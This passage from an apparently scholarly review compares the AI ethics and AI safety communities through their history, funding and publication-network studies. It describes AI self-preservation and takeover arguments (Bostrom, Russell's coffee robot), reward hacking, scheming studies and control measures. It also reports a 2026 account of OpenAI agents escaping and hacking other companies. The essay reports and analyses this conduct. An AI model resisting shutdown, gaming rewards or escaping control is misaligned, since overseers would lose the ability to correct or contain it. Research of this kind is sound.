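It is also unclear whether the signatories belong to AI ethics. None of the 40 whose names appear on the letter gives a job title in AI or computing, and several teach English. If refusing an AI product on ethical grounds is enough to join the camp, AI ethics includes many people outside the research community that attends FAccT. If it isn't, the two-camp division leaves the signatories out.

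### Does refusal give up influence?

A reformist can reply that companies will build these systems anyway, and that people who refuse them lose their say in how they are built. If the most critical teachers won't join the committee that chooses their school's chatbot, less critical ones will choose it. *'It Will Stunt My Growth as a Teacher'* (Langreo, 2025) reports that more American states and school districts are issuing guidance on AI, and somebody has to write it. The Austin searches are another example, because a city that bans face recognition has no control over the accuracy of its neighbour's software.

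People who refuse AI reject the idea that its spread is inevitable. Bender and Hanna make this case in *The AI Con*, and Mulvihill (2026), in *CBR*, describes the book's last chapter in these terms. AI's spread depends on people's cooperation, since a school's chatbot needs teachers who will use it and an AI company needs writing to train on. In *Taking on the AI Con* (Hendrix, 2025), Hanna points to the Writers Guild of America, whose members struck for 148 days in 2023 and won contract terms on generative AI. She thinks organised workers have been among the most effective checks on AI in places without regulation, including the United States.

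Abolitionists can argue that insiders can change only some of what a company does. Companies lowered their error rates within months of *Gender Shades*, but they stopped selling to police only after mass protests. Critics who stay inside a company may also give it credibility it hasn't earned, which is Green's worry about ethics-washing.

Refusal seems to work when the other side needs something from the people who refuse. Hollywood studios needed scripts, and Milwaukee's police said they valued public trust more than the software. A single lecturer who won't use a chatbot has much less to bargain with. The larger movements that McQuillan hopes for have also done poorly, and a review of his 2022 book, *Resisting AI*, calls their recent record "tragically meager". Even successful refusals have tended to end in rules about how to use AI, which is what reformists wanted. Threatening to refuse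 may still be the best way to get those rules, in which case reformists and supporters of refusal need each other more than they admit.

### How far apart the stances are

Reformists and abolitionists disagree about what to do with an AI system at least as much as the ethics and safety camps do. A reformist who tests a chatbot for racial bias and a safety researcher who tests it for dangerous advice could use most of the same methods, and both expect the company to release it once it passes. An abolitionist may not want the product to exist, and is closer on that point to people in AI safety who want to halt the development of advanced AI, though for very different reasons.

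The ethics stances are much closer to each other on which harms matter. Reformists and abolitionists both start from people whom AI systems already treat badly, and they use the same evidence. Some people do both kinds of work, such as Buolamwini, who audits and campaigns. Buolamwini's testimony to Congress, *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), was for a hearing on how face recognition affects civil rights and liberties, a much wider subject than error rates.

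The texts that argue for refusal or abolition are also the most hostile to AI safety. Bender and Hanna treat people who fear superhuman AI and people who promote it as, in KQED's words, "flip sides of the same coin", because both believe the machines will become enormously powerful. McQuillan says the idea of artificial general intelligence, a machine that can understand anything a person can, is inseparable from attempts to justify racial superiority. The educators' letter rejects the expectation that such a machine will make human intellectual work obsolete.

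Reformist work doesn't depend on beliefs about superhuman AI. An auditor who measures error rates on faces will get the same results whether they think superhuman AI is five years away or impossible. The usual picture of two hostile camps therefore fits McQuillan, Bender and Hanna much better than the auditors.

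## The founding papers and institutions of AI safety

AI safety began with far fewer people than AI ethics. Several of them first set out to build the kind of AI they later warned about, which helps explain why so many people in the field work at AI companies and why they disagree about whether those companies should continue their work.

### Early warnings

In a 1951 BBC talk, the mathematician Alan Turing said that a machine able to think might do so more intelligently than people. In another talk that year, he predicted that such machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage "take control". Scholars disagree about how seriously he meant this, because he enjoyed teasing intellectuals who thought no machine could do their jobs. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), warned of a catastrophe in which machines dominate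 people in a 1960 essay quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good supplied the argument that later writers relied on. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses anybody at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, a process Good called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Most later work on alignment is about that condition. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, repeated the passage in *Technological Singularity*. Yet Good wanted people to build the machine, and his paper opens with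 the claim that human survival depends on building it early.

### MIRI, Oxford and Cambridge

Eliezer Yudkowsky at first shared Good's hopes. In 2000 he and two others founded the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By its own account, the institute's original aim was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky decided that getting such an AI to share human values would be a problem, and the institute switched to working on that. He also wrote the blog posts that led to LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers still publish. From 2013 to 2018 MIRI worked on the mathematical foundations of alignment. By 2020 its leaders doubted that this research would succeed in time, and after ChatGPT started a public argument about human extinction, they turned to persuading governments and voters.

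MIRI's account of itself, like any organisation's, is a poor guide to its importance, but what it says about its changes of mind is believable, since few groups would invent a record of failed plans. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* provides outside evidence of MIRI's influence, reporting that many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writing, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, with drawing them into the field.

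Academic work on AI safety grew out of the broader study of human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and a philosopher, an astronomer and a co-founder of Skype started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. Both studied AI alongside threats such as engineered pandemics. Oxford closed Bostrom's institute in 2024.

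Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the argument in the form most people in the field know. How intelligent a system is tells you little about its goals, so a brilliant machine could have a pointless one, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Almost any goal would give it a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the second point with a robot that fetches coffee: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." If a machine became far more capable than people before anyone noticed a problem with its goal, nobody could correct it. It could do harm without malice if its goal left out something people need.

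Scientists soon gave the cause public support. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) reports that an open letter calling for safe and beneficial AI drew over 8,000 signatures, and that several thousand AI researchers endorsed the principles from a 2017 conference at Asilomar, California. It also lists Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the AI Now Institute together as research centres set up by one "AI community". So in early 2020 someone close to these events could still describe institutions from both camps as products of a single movement.

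### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, most of them at Google or OpenAI, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Roytburg and Miller treat it as the point where philosophical worries became a technical research agenda. The paper names five problems and uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example.

- Negative side effects are damage the robot does because nobody told it not to, as when it knocks over a vase on the quickest route to the dirt.
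- Reward hacking would be switching off its own camera, if its score depends on seeing no mess.
- Scalable oversight is a problem because its owner can't check every decision, such as whether an object on the floor is a sweet wrapper or somebody's phone.
- Safe exploration means learning by trial and error without disasters. The robot may try new ways to mop, but it shouldn't try a wet mop on an electrical socket.
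- Distributional shift is a change between training and use. Habits that were harmless in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

Side effects and reward hacking come from giving the machine the wrong goal. Oversight is difficult even when the goal is right, because checking the machine's work takes a lot of time and resources. Exploration and distributional shift problems arise from how the machine learns.

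None of the five problems requires a superhuman machine. The face-analysis programs in *Gender Shades* may well have failed because of distributional shift, if their makers trained them on photographs unlike the faces they later had to classify. But Amodei and his co-authors listed fairness, privacy and security as related problems for other researchers, and Roytburg and Miller trace the agenda back to Bostrom, treating side effects as a small-scale version of his paperclip machine. A researcher could work on any of the five out of fear of extinction or to stop a robot from breaking vases, and might write the same paper either way.

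### Companies and money

Some people also started AI companies partly because they feared unsafe AI. McLean's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) notes that DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg is on record as largely motivated by AI safety, that safety was a stated purpose of OpenAI, and that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't careful enough. Amodei and Olah were among Anthropic's founders.

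The companies' alignment teams have access to the best models, and many researchers believe they must work there to do anything relevant. Researchers who join them accept limits on what they publish. An anonymous former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, though this single account doesn't show how other companies behave. Companies have also closed some of their alignment teams, so a job there doesn't guarantee that the work will last.

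Outside the companies, most of the money has come from effective altruists. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried set up the FTX Future Fund, which paid for research, media and training, and dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt. Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls transformative AI, according to Transformer, which Coefficient also funds. The same circle of donors supports MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers whose applications have risen about twentyfold in three years. American government agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so people who want to do it independently have few other places to apply for funding.

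### The engineers who had the word first

Engineers who work on aircraft and industrial robots used the word "safety" for their own practice long before AI safety had its founding papers and institutions. Francis Rhys Ward, who worked in the University of York's programme on autonomous systems before turning to alignment, describes their method in *A tale of two research communities* (University of York, 2020). Engineers set safety requirements for a system, then gather evidence from tests, simulations and expert judgement that it meets them. For a warehouse robot, one requirement might be that it always stops half a metre short of a person.

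This works when people can list in advance what must not happen. Alignment researchers worry about a system that meets every requirement on the list while its makers are watching, then behaves differently later because its goals are wrong. Some of their recent work still resembles the engineers' approach. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit, wants to check whether an AI could get round the measures that contain it, whatever its goals are. Aircraft engineers similarly assume that a part may fail and design the rest of the aircraft to allow for that.

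Harding and Kirk-Giannini, in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), object both to defining the field by future catastrophes and to treating it as a branch of safety engineering. They would count as AI safety any work that aims to prevent harm from AI systems, including work on bias and privacy. That would make most AI ethics researchers safety researchers, whether or not they accept the label.

### One community or many opinions?

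In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began to study how this small network had gained so much influence. Ahmed says in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that they started with the FTX Future Fund to see who did AI safety work. They then examined how members produce and pass on ideas through web forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues conclude that these people form one "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge.

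Ahmed and colleagues illustrate how the AI safety community grows with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and spends the evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. They found that members came mostly from computer science, engineering, mathematics and physics, with some from philosophy, and had read the same few books. Members posted research without peer review and quickly built on each other's work. They took the community's ideas with them when they moved into companies, universities and policy organisations.

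Starting from one effective-altruist fund probably influenced the result, because it leads to people connected through effective altruism and may miss safety researchers who never applied to the fund. The fund's list also included computer science professors who took the money to get out of a term's teaching and, as Ahmed told Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, thought of it as just another grant. Ahmed has also worked at the AI Now Institute, so this is partly one camp's view of the other. But Transformer, whose main funder belongs to the network, describes the same closeness, with researchers who live, work and socialise in a few buildings around San Francisco and London.

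Euan McLean, who works for the non-profit safety research organization FAR.AI, interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked each what the first human-level AI would look like, how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, what could prevent one, which research was most promising, and what mistakes the field had made.

| View | Held it | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|
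| The first human-level AI will be much like current language models | 7 | 4 |
| A misaligned AI could take over | 7 | 2 |
| Regulation could help prevent a catastrophe | 7 | 2 |
| Interpretability is among the most promising research | 6 | 2 |
| Campaigning for a pause is right | 1 | 3 |

The rows don't add up to 17 because not every subject came up in every interview. The numbers are minimums, and McLean warns against treating his sample as representative. He chose people partly for their variety of opinion, which exaggerates disagreement, but they all took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, which hides some of it. Nobody from MIRI was available, although many interviewees criticised it. One interviewee, Adam Gleave, founded the organisation McLean works for.

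Even so, in the interviews, people the field counts as experts reject its best-known argument. Alex Turner said that the takeover story assumed machines would take requests too literally, like a genie, whereas you can ask a language model for a short program in a few words and usually get what you had in mind. Defenders can reply that understanding a request isn't the same as caring about it. The most common complaint, from nine people, was that the field relied too much on abstract arguments like Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's. Eight called it too insular, and two of them thought it had dismissed AI ethics too quickly. Gleave gave the example of toxic language, saying that stopping a model from producing it is a good test of whether you can align a model at all.

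Ahmed found one community and McLean found many opinions, but these findings are compatible. People who share books, friends and funders can still disagree about what will happen, and an outsider is more likely to notice what they share.

Some of this is now out of date. Three of McLean's interviewees complained that the field had neglected the public and governments, but these are now MIRI's main audience. People also no longer have to rely on thought experiments to argue that AI systems can escape control. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents broke loose inside the company in May 2026, reached the internet, and by July were hacking other companies.

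### Stop, or make it safer from inside

The deepest disagreement in 2026 is about whether anyone should be building more capable AI at all, and MIRI thinks no one should. *The Problem* (Bensinger and colleagues, 2025) predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) drafts the kind of treaty MIRI wants, which would halt dangerous advances but let people keep the AI applications that are safe today. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls on governments to act without waiting for another warning.

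The other side includes Amodei and Evan Hubinger at Anthropic and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind, who try to make the most advanced models safer while their employers build them. They argue that somebody will build such systems anyway, and that researchers can only learn to align the most capable models by working on them. Critics think this has made the race worse. Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher, told McLean that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

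The main question is whether a careful company restrains its rivals or just gives them another competitor. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development, a statement that MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) quotes with approval. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the two companies' agreement in September rare, but added that other forces were still pushing for speed. This is some evidence of restraint, but wanting the option to pause is a much weaker commitment than pausing. The same month, according to Bashir (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Resigns*, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to superintelligence. In November the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive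 self-improvement* (2026) attacked the company for trying to build AI that can improve itself, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion.

Some people oppose a pause for reasons other than protecting their jobs at AI companies. Nora Belrose, who wants powerful AI to be open to everyone, argues that a pause would leave alignment researchers testing their ideas on weak models, push other work to places with looser rules, and make a sudden jump in AI capabilities more likely when the pause ended.

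### Theory or experiments

Researchers are much less evenly divided over theory and experiments. John Wentworth still works on mathematical theories of agents, and other theorists continue too. But Adrià Garriga-Alonso told McLean that theory-only projects hadn't worked well and that the current ones wouldn't either. Hubinger said theory was the best approach available when there were no capable models to experiment on, but that now "the best work to do is all empirical". MIRI, once the home of theory, said in its 2025 fundraising appeal that it supports only "a small amount" of in-house technical alignment research.

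Researchers now disagree about which experiments to do. Hubinger thinks only interpretability, the attempt to read a model's internal workings, can reliably rule out deception. Ajeya Cotra preferred testing what models do. She thought this could give people up to 85% of what they need, while interpretability aimed to provide all of it but had made no headway. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has called the enthusiasm for interpretability "misguided", and Google DeepMind has scaled back some of its interpretability work.

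Experiments can mislead too. Transformer describes a paper that compares studies of "scheming" AI with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language, in which researchers were too ready to see the results they hoped for. The paper treats the danger as serious and calls for stricter methods. MIRI's supporters can add that good behaviour in a weaker model is little evidence of how a far stronger one will behave.

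### Longtermist or ordinary reasons

Longtermists hold that the interests of people who may live in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so he considers extinction worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because it would also prevent all later lives. Bostrom and the philosopher William MacAskill make similar arguments.

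But people can fear extinction without accepting longtermism. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years. With about eight billion people alive, that is an expected 800 million deaths, even without counting future generations. The sooner people expect superhuman AI, the less their concern about extinction needs to depend on longtermism.

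Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, told McLean that longtermism was developed to make AI safety rank as the most important cause in effective altruists' calculations. She may be right about how it has been used, but Yudkowsky was worried about AI more than a decade before the term "longtermism" existed.

### Who would refuse whose label

Elmore describes the conflict as "the AGI companies versus everyone else", which groups an alignment researcher at Anthropic with the companies, though that researcher would certainly claim the name "AI safety". A York engineer might accept the name but object that the others had taken it over. Turner would accept it too but wouldn't want to be counted among those predicting an AI takeover. These are inferences from what people argue, because few have said publicly which labels they refuse.

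Émile Torres is an exception who switched camps. Torres told Hendrix about spending ten years in the movement that produced AI safety, much of that time working on safety, before turning to AI ethics and social justice. Torres now traces both the safety field and the leading AI companies to the same utopian ideologies. This one case doesn't show how often people switch.

The founding record of AI safety, like that of AI ethics, makes well-known groups look bigger than they are. MIRI (2025) had about seven people working on communications, and its fame is weak evidence of how many safety researchers want a halt. The record also leaves out people who don't fit the founders' story. Gillian Hadfield, one of McLean's 17 experts, worries mainly that AI systems will not follow society's rules and that people will therefore stop trusting banks and courts. She wants safety researchers to learn from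 social scientists. Belrose thinks extreme inequality is a likelier catastrophe than an AI takeover. Their answers would not have seemed out of place in a study of AI ethics.

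## Publication data on who writes with whom and about what

Publication records show who has worked with whom among thousands of people beyond the few dozen well-known ones in the founding histories. Two large studies use these records to measure how separate AI ethics and AI safety are, and two smaller ones examine only AI safety.

### Building the network

Roytburg and Miller started with all 102,329 papers from 12 conference series held between 2020 and 2025. Four of the series cover machine learning and five cover language technology. The other three are FAccT, AIES and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

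Roytburg and Miller then kept only the 11,831 papers that matched at least one of their safety or ethics keywords. In a trial on 225 hand-labelled papers, the keywords matched 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but the false positive rates were 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. So they had a language model read the titles and abstracts and discard papers whose main topic was something else, which left 6,442. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

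However, the camp labels still came from the keywords, and a paper that matched both lists was labeled mixed. The safety list includes ordinary words such as "testing" and "validation", so a gender bias audit that mentions testing would be labeled mixed.

The network links two authors if they have written a paper together. Roytburg and Miller included only people with at least two papers in the collection, which reduced the number of authors from 20,690 to 4,564. The network therefore leaves out newcomers and occasional contributors to either field.

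### How separate the authors are

Roytburg and Miller's homophily of 83.1% means that about five in six co-authorships link members of the same camp. Of the 4,564 authors, 1,233 had only safety papers and 1,003 had only ethics papers. If these 2,236 people picked co-authors at random, the share of ties within a camp would be

(1,233/2,236)² + (1,003/2,236)² ≈ 0.304 + 0.201 = 0.505, or about 51%

Correcting the 83.1% figure for chance, as Cohen's kappa does, gives a score of about 0.66, where 0 means random mixing and 1 means complete separation.

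This calculation has a problem, because a safety-only author and an ethics-only author can never share a paper. A shared paper would count towards both their records, so at least one of them would no longer have papers from only one camp. Homophily among those 2,236 people therefore has to be 100%, and every tie between camps must involve at least one of the 2,328 mixed authors.

Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they counted mixed authors in the 83.1%, but their other figures imply that they assigned each one to either safety or ethics, presumably whichever field most of the author's keywords came from. They report that 73.5% of safety researchers' ties are with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties are with other ethics researchers. All three percentages fit if, out of every 1,000 ties, 469 link two safety authors, 362 link two ethics authors and 169 link one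 of each, which leaves no ties for a third group. Their description of the 83.1% as collaboration between authors "exclusively focused" on one field can't be right, since about half the authors in the network aren't. The 51% expected by chance still holds, because calculating it from these 1,000 ties instead of from the number of authors gives the same result.

But 51% is probably too low a bar, because an author's label depends on the papers they share with others. A safety paper written by two people pushes both towards the safety side. Suppose there were no camps, a coin toss decided whether each paper was about safety or ethics, and everyone wrote two papers, each with different people. If an author had one paper of each kind, another coin toss would decide their side. Two people who shared a safety paper would then each have a 75% chance of ending up on the safety side, so they would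 land on the same side 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Homophily would be 62.5% even though nobody had any loyalty to a camp.

Neither of Roytburg and Miller's statistical checks accounts for this. One shuffles the authors' labels, and the other rewires the co-authorships while keeping each author's number of ties. Both break the connection between the label and the shared paper. A fairer check would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate each author's side.

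Their second network largely avoids the problem. It links two papers if they share an author, and each paper's label comes only from its own words. Homophily in this network is 71.2%. By the same arithmetic, chance would give about 52%, so the corrected score is about 0.40 instead of 0.66. More than half of the links from safety papers (53.5%) lead to ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller take the lower figure to mean that a few bridging authors make the literature look more integrated than the people are. But it is at least as likely that the figure for authors is too high.

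People who write about one of these subjects tend to write about it again, and with others who do the same, but the separation is a good deal weaker than five ties in six suggests. The count of authors gives the same impression. If everyone had written exactly two papers and picked the subject of each at random from the collection, about 41% would have stayed within one camp. The actual share is 49%. The real gap is probably somewhat bigger than these 8 points, because many authors have more than two papers and so more chances to write about the other subject.

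### Steps between people

Roytburg and Miller also counted how many co-authorships separate one person from another. Dario Amodei wrote *AI safety via debate* (2018) with Geoffrey Irving. Irving later co-wrote *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models* (2021) with Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist known for criticism of biased training data, so Amodei and Birhane are two steps apart. Both papers came out as preprints, which Roytburg and Miller leave out, so their network will miss some links like these. The 2021 paper had 23 authors, and a tie between two of them may mean very little.

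The table gives the share of pairs in the network that are within a certain number of steps of each other.

| Pair | Within 3 steps | Within 5 steps | Within 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two safety authors | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Two ethics authors | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One of each | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

Roytburg and Miller stress that only 16.9% of cross-camp pairs connect within five steps, compared with 21.5% under a random labelling of the same network. The 21.5% is hard to reconcile with the table. Shuffling labels among the same people can't change the share of all pairs that connect within five steps, which is about 18.6% if the camps have roughly the sizes given above. The higher figure may come from a pool that includes more mixed authors, who tend to have more papers and therefore more connections. If 18.6% is the right comparison, the shortfall is under two percentage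 points.

The second row of the table shows that an ethics researcher is less likely to be within five steps of another ethics researcher than of a safety researcher. Safety authors are tightly connected and ethics authors are not, which fits the fields' histories, since safety grew out of a small network of friends and ethics out of several older disciplines. If the two were separate camps, researchers in each should be closer to one another than to outsiders, but by this measure only safety researchers are.

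### Bridge authors

A bridge author is a researcher whose co-authorships connect the two groups. Irving and Atoosa Kasirzadeh are both bridge authors. Kasirzadeh co-wrote the 2021 paper on ethical and social risks and a long 2024 survey of open problems in alignment.

Roytburg and Miller claim in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. The matching figure in their results is about bridge authors, but the word "papers" remains in the version published in July 2026. Roytburg and Miller took the shortest route between each safety author and each ethics author, and counted how many of these routes pass through the authors with the most co-authors.

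| Share of cross-camp routes passing through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Co-authorships rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

More than half of the routes between the camps pass through about 46 people, or 1% of the network. Routes between almost any two groups of researchers run through whoever has the most co-authors. When the camp labels are replaced with meaningless ones, 52.9% of the routes between the groups still pass through the same people, and the real camps raise that share by at most five percentage points.

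Roytburg and Miller also call the connection fragile. They report that it collapsed much faster than in the comparison networks when they removed the best-connected authors in stages, but their table doesn't support this. After they removed 200 authors, the share of routes through the top 5% fell from 88.1% to 50.8% in the real network. That is about as much as with shuffled labels (86.4% to 47.5%) and much less than with rewired co-authorships (77.0% to 18.3%).

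There is better evidence that bridge authors matter. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, homophily among the rest rose from 83.1% to 90.7%, so the best-connected researchers do cross between the camps more than others. They may do so because they run large groups whose students work on different things. A professor with one student on bias and another on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) would connect the two fields even if no one in the group thought about the division.

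Much of the separation could also come from people's professions or employers rather than the camps. Roytburg and Miller can't rule this out because they didn't compare engineers only with engineers, or people at one company only with each other.

### Four ways to treat the other field

Co-authorship can't show what researchers think of each other's work, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model read 3,536 of the 3,555 papers in their collection. The other 19 had no full text online. The model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement, which is how directly it deals with the other field's positions and priorities, and on integration, which is how far it brings the concerns of both fields together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted scores below 3 as low, which gives four modes, one for each combination of high and low scores.

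- Disengagement is low on both. A paper on how to train a model with mislabelled data, which never brings up AI ethics, is an example.
- Radical confrontation is high engagement with low integration. Some ethics papers argue that fears of losing control of AI assume it works far better than many deployed systems do.
- Compartmentalised coexistence is low engagement with high integration. A safety paper might treat discrimination as one of the harms to test for and never discuss what ethics researchers have argued about it.
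- Critical bridging is high on both, as when a paper takes reward modelling, a method for training AI on human preferences, and asks whose preferences it should learn.

| Mode | Ethics papers | Safety papers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.4% |
| Radical confrontation | 26 (1.5%) | 6 (0.3%) | 32 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | 24 (1.4%) | 48 (2.7%) | 72 |
| Critical bridging | 21 (1.2%) | 38 (2.1%) | 59 |

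The model was instructed to give a paper the lowest mark for engagement unless it addressed the other field as a field, so an ethics paper about alignment or a safety paper that also covered fairness could get that mark. The 95.4% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the two camps ignore each other. Most scientific papers don't discuss the positions of neighbouring fields. Nobody has counted how often computer vision papers discuss the positions of speech recognition, and without a comparison like that we can't tell whether 95.4% is unusual.

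A quarter of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers mention the other field, usually in passing.

Only 32 of the 3,536 papers aim to reject the other side's framing, which is hard to reconcile with Aaronson's remark about mutual contempt. But the collection leaves out forums and social media, where researchers may be ruder than in conference papers.

Most of the published hostility comes from AI ethics. Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, while safety papers are about twice as likely to take up ethical concerns without arguing about them. This fits a common complaint in AI ethics that fear of extinction draws money and attention away from present harms, since people in AI safety have much less reason to feel crowded out. The difference may also be one of genre, because FAccT and AIES publish argumentative essays, which company robustness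 teams rarely write. A safety researcher who thinks AI ethics is misguided would probably say so on a forum rather than in a paper.

### How far to trust the scores

To check the model, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves. These were all 172 papers that the model had first placed in one of the three rarer modes, plus 100 that it had classified as disengaged. Cohen's kappa between their scores and the model's was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, well above chance but far from good. They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own scores where they found those reasons justified, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. They call this later agreement substantial, but it isn't independent, because they had read the model's reasons before revising their scores.

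The number of bridging papers is also less certain than it looks. The model classified about 3,360 papers as disengaged, and people checked only 100 of these. If the model was wrong about 2% of them, there would be 67 more papers that engage with the other field or draw on both, in addition to the 163 in the table. The share of disengaged papers would still be well over 90%. The comparison between ethics and safety is less secure because it relies on groups as small as six papers.

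### Shared problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers by the risks they address and the remedies they propose. Some subjects appear almost entirely in one field. Only the ethics papers deal much with racial disparity, facial recognition or the lack of a way to appeal against automated decisions, and only they propose having the people affected help design a system. Catastrophic risk, hidden backdoors in models and circuit analysis (tracing which parts of a network do what) appear almost entirely in the safety papers.

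Other subjects appear in both fields, mainly systems that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and secrecy about training data. But researchers in the two fields often want different things from the same subject. An ethics researcher who asks for an explanation may have in mind a loan applicant who wants to know what to change before applying again, so the explanation has to be short and usable by a member of the public. A safety researcher may want to know whether a model is planning something that its answers don't reveal, and that explanation might be a technical diagram that only a few specialists can read. Calling both kinds of explanation "transparency" makes the fields look closer than they are.

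The two fields engage each other most directly over what AI systems should value. Of the 59 bridging papers, 18 deal with moral reasoning, about three times the rate among disengaged papers, and 15 deal with reward modelling, about two and a half times the rate. Confrontational papers also concentrate on this topic, often questioning whether one system can have a single set of values when people disagree so much about theirs. About a fifth of the disengaged papers are about making systems robust to attack or bad data, but none of the 59 bridging papers or the 32 confrontational ones are. This supports the suspicion that profession matters as much as camp, because the engaged papers share a focus on norms and government, and engineers in either field seldom write them.

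The 163 papers that engage or integrate also seem to agree on a lot. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, list the risks and remedies that each paper treats as central and record its position on them. Of the 1,254 entries, about 71% were endorsements, 26% were qualified, and only 1.4% were rejections, which is surprisingly few given that 32 of the papers are confrontational. Nobody checked the entries against an independent reading, and the model may have overstated the agreement.

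Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the wording of AI safety and AI ethics papers has grown more similar over the years, mostly because safety papers have moved towards ethics papers. They warn that AI writing tools could be responsible, since these make all scientific prose more alike.

### Inside AI safety

Both large studies treat AI safety as a single field, but two smaller ones give reason to doubt that it is. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers that argue for making AI systems safe, most of them peer-reviewed. On 1 November 2023, they searched two large indexes of academic journals and conferences for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed the references of 11 influential papers to include work that hadn't been peer-reviewed. The two searches found 2,783 papers, which they read and narrowed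 to 383.

They sorted these by type of risk and found eight. The most common was noise and outliers, where a system makes mistakes on messy or unusual data. The rarest was undesirable behaviour, which includes machines that cheat on their own reward or resist correction, and the few papers about human extinction. They conclude that AI safety is mostly a continuation of ordinary safety engineering. Kasirzadeh adds in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Tech Policy Press) that a narrow focus on extinction sidelines the engineers who are already fixing today's brittle systems.

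This result is partly due to the search terms. "Robust" is a very common word in machine learning, so searching for it finds many people who work on messy data. The review also leaves out most preprints and the forums where much of the work on existential risk first appears, and it includes nothing later than 1 November 2023. It is therefore weak evidence about what the self-described AI safety community works on, but much better evidence that many researchers work on the safety of AI systems, in the plain sense of the word, without belonging to that community. A rule based on subject would put these researchers in the safety camp, but a rule based on self-description might not.

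Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also let a program group the terms in the 383 papers by how often they occur together, without telling it which groups to expect. It found four clusters:

- people and society, including trust and accountability
- safe reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error without doing damage
- the reliability of classification programs
- attacks on AI systems and defences against them

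The first is the largest, and a reader who saw only its vocabulary could easily take it for FAccT's.

The other small study maps co-authorship in 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, which a team of social-science doctoral students compiled by hand from reading lists, forums and the work of prominent researchers. More than 95% of the 1,815 authors are connected through some chain of co-authors, but people at universities and people at companies form separate clusters. The three largest AI companies produce more papers than any other institution but collaborate less with outsiders. Fewer than a tenth of the authors have more than one affiliation across these papers, often because they moved between a university and a company in mid-career, but they are heavily overrepresented among the people who do most to connect the rest. So AI safety also has bridge authors, who connect universities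 with companies.

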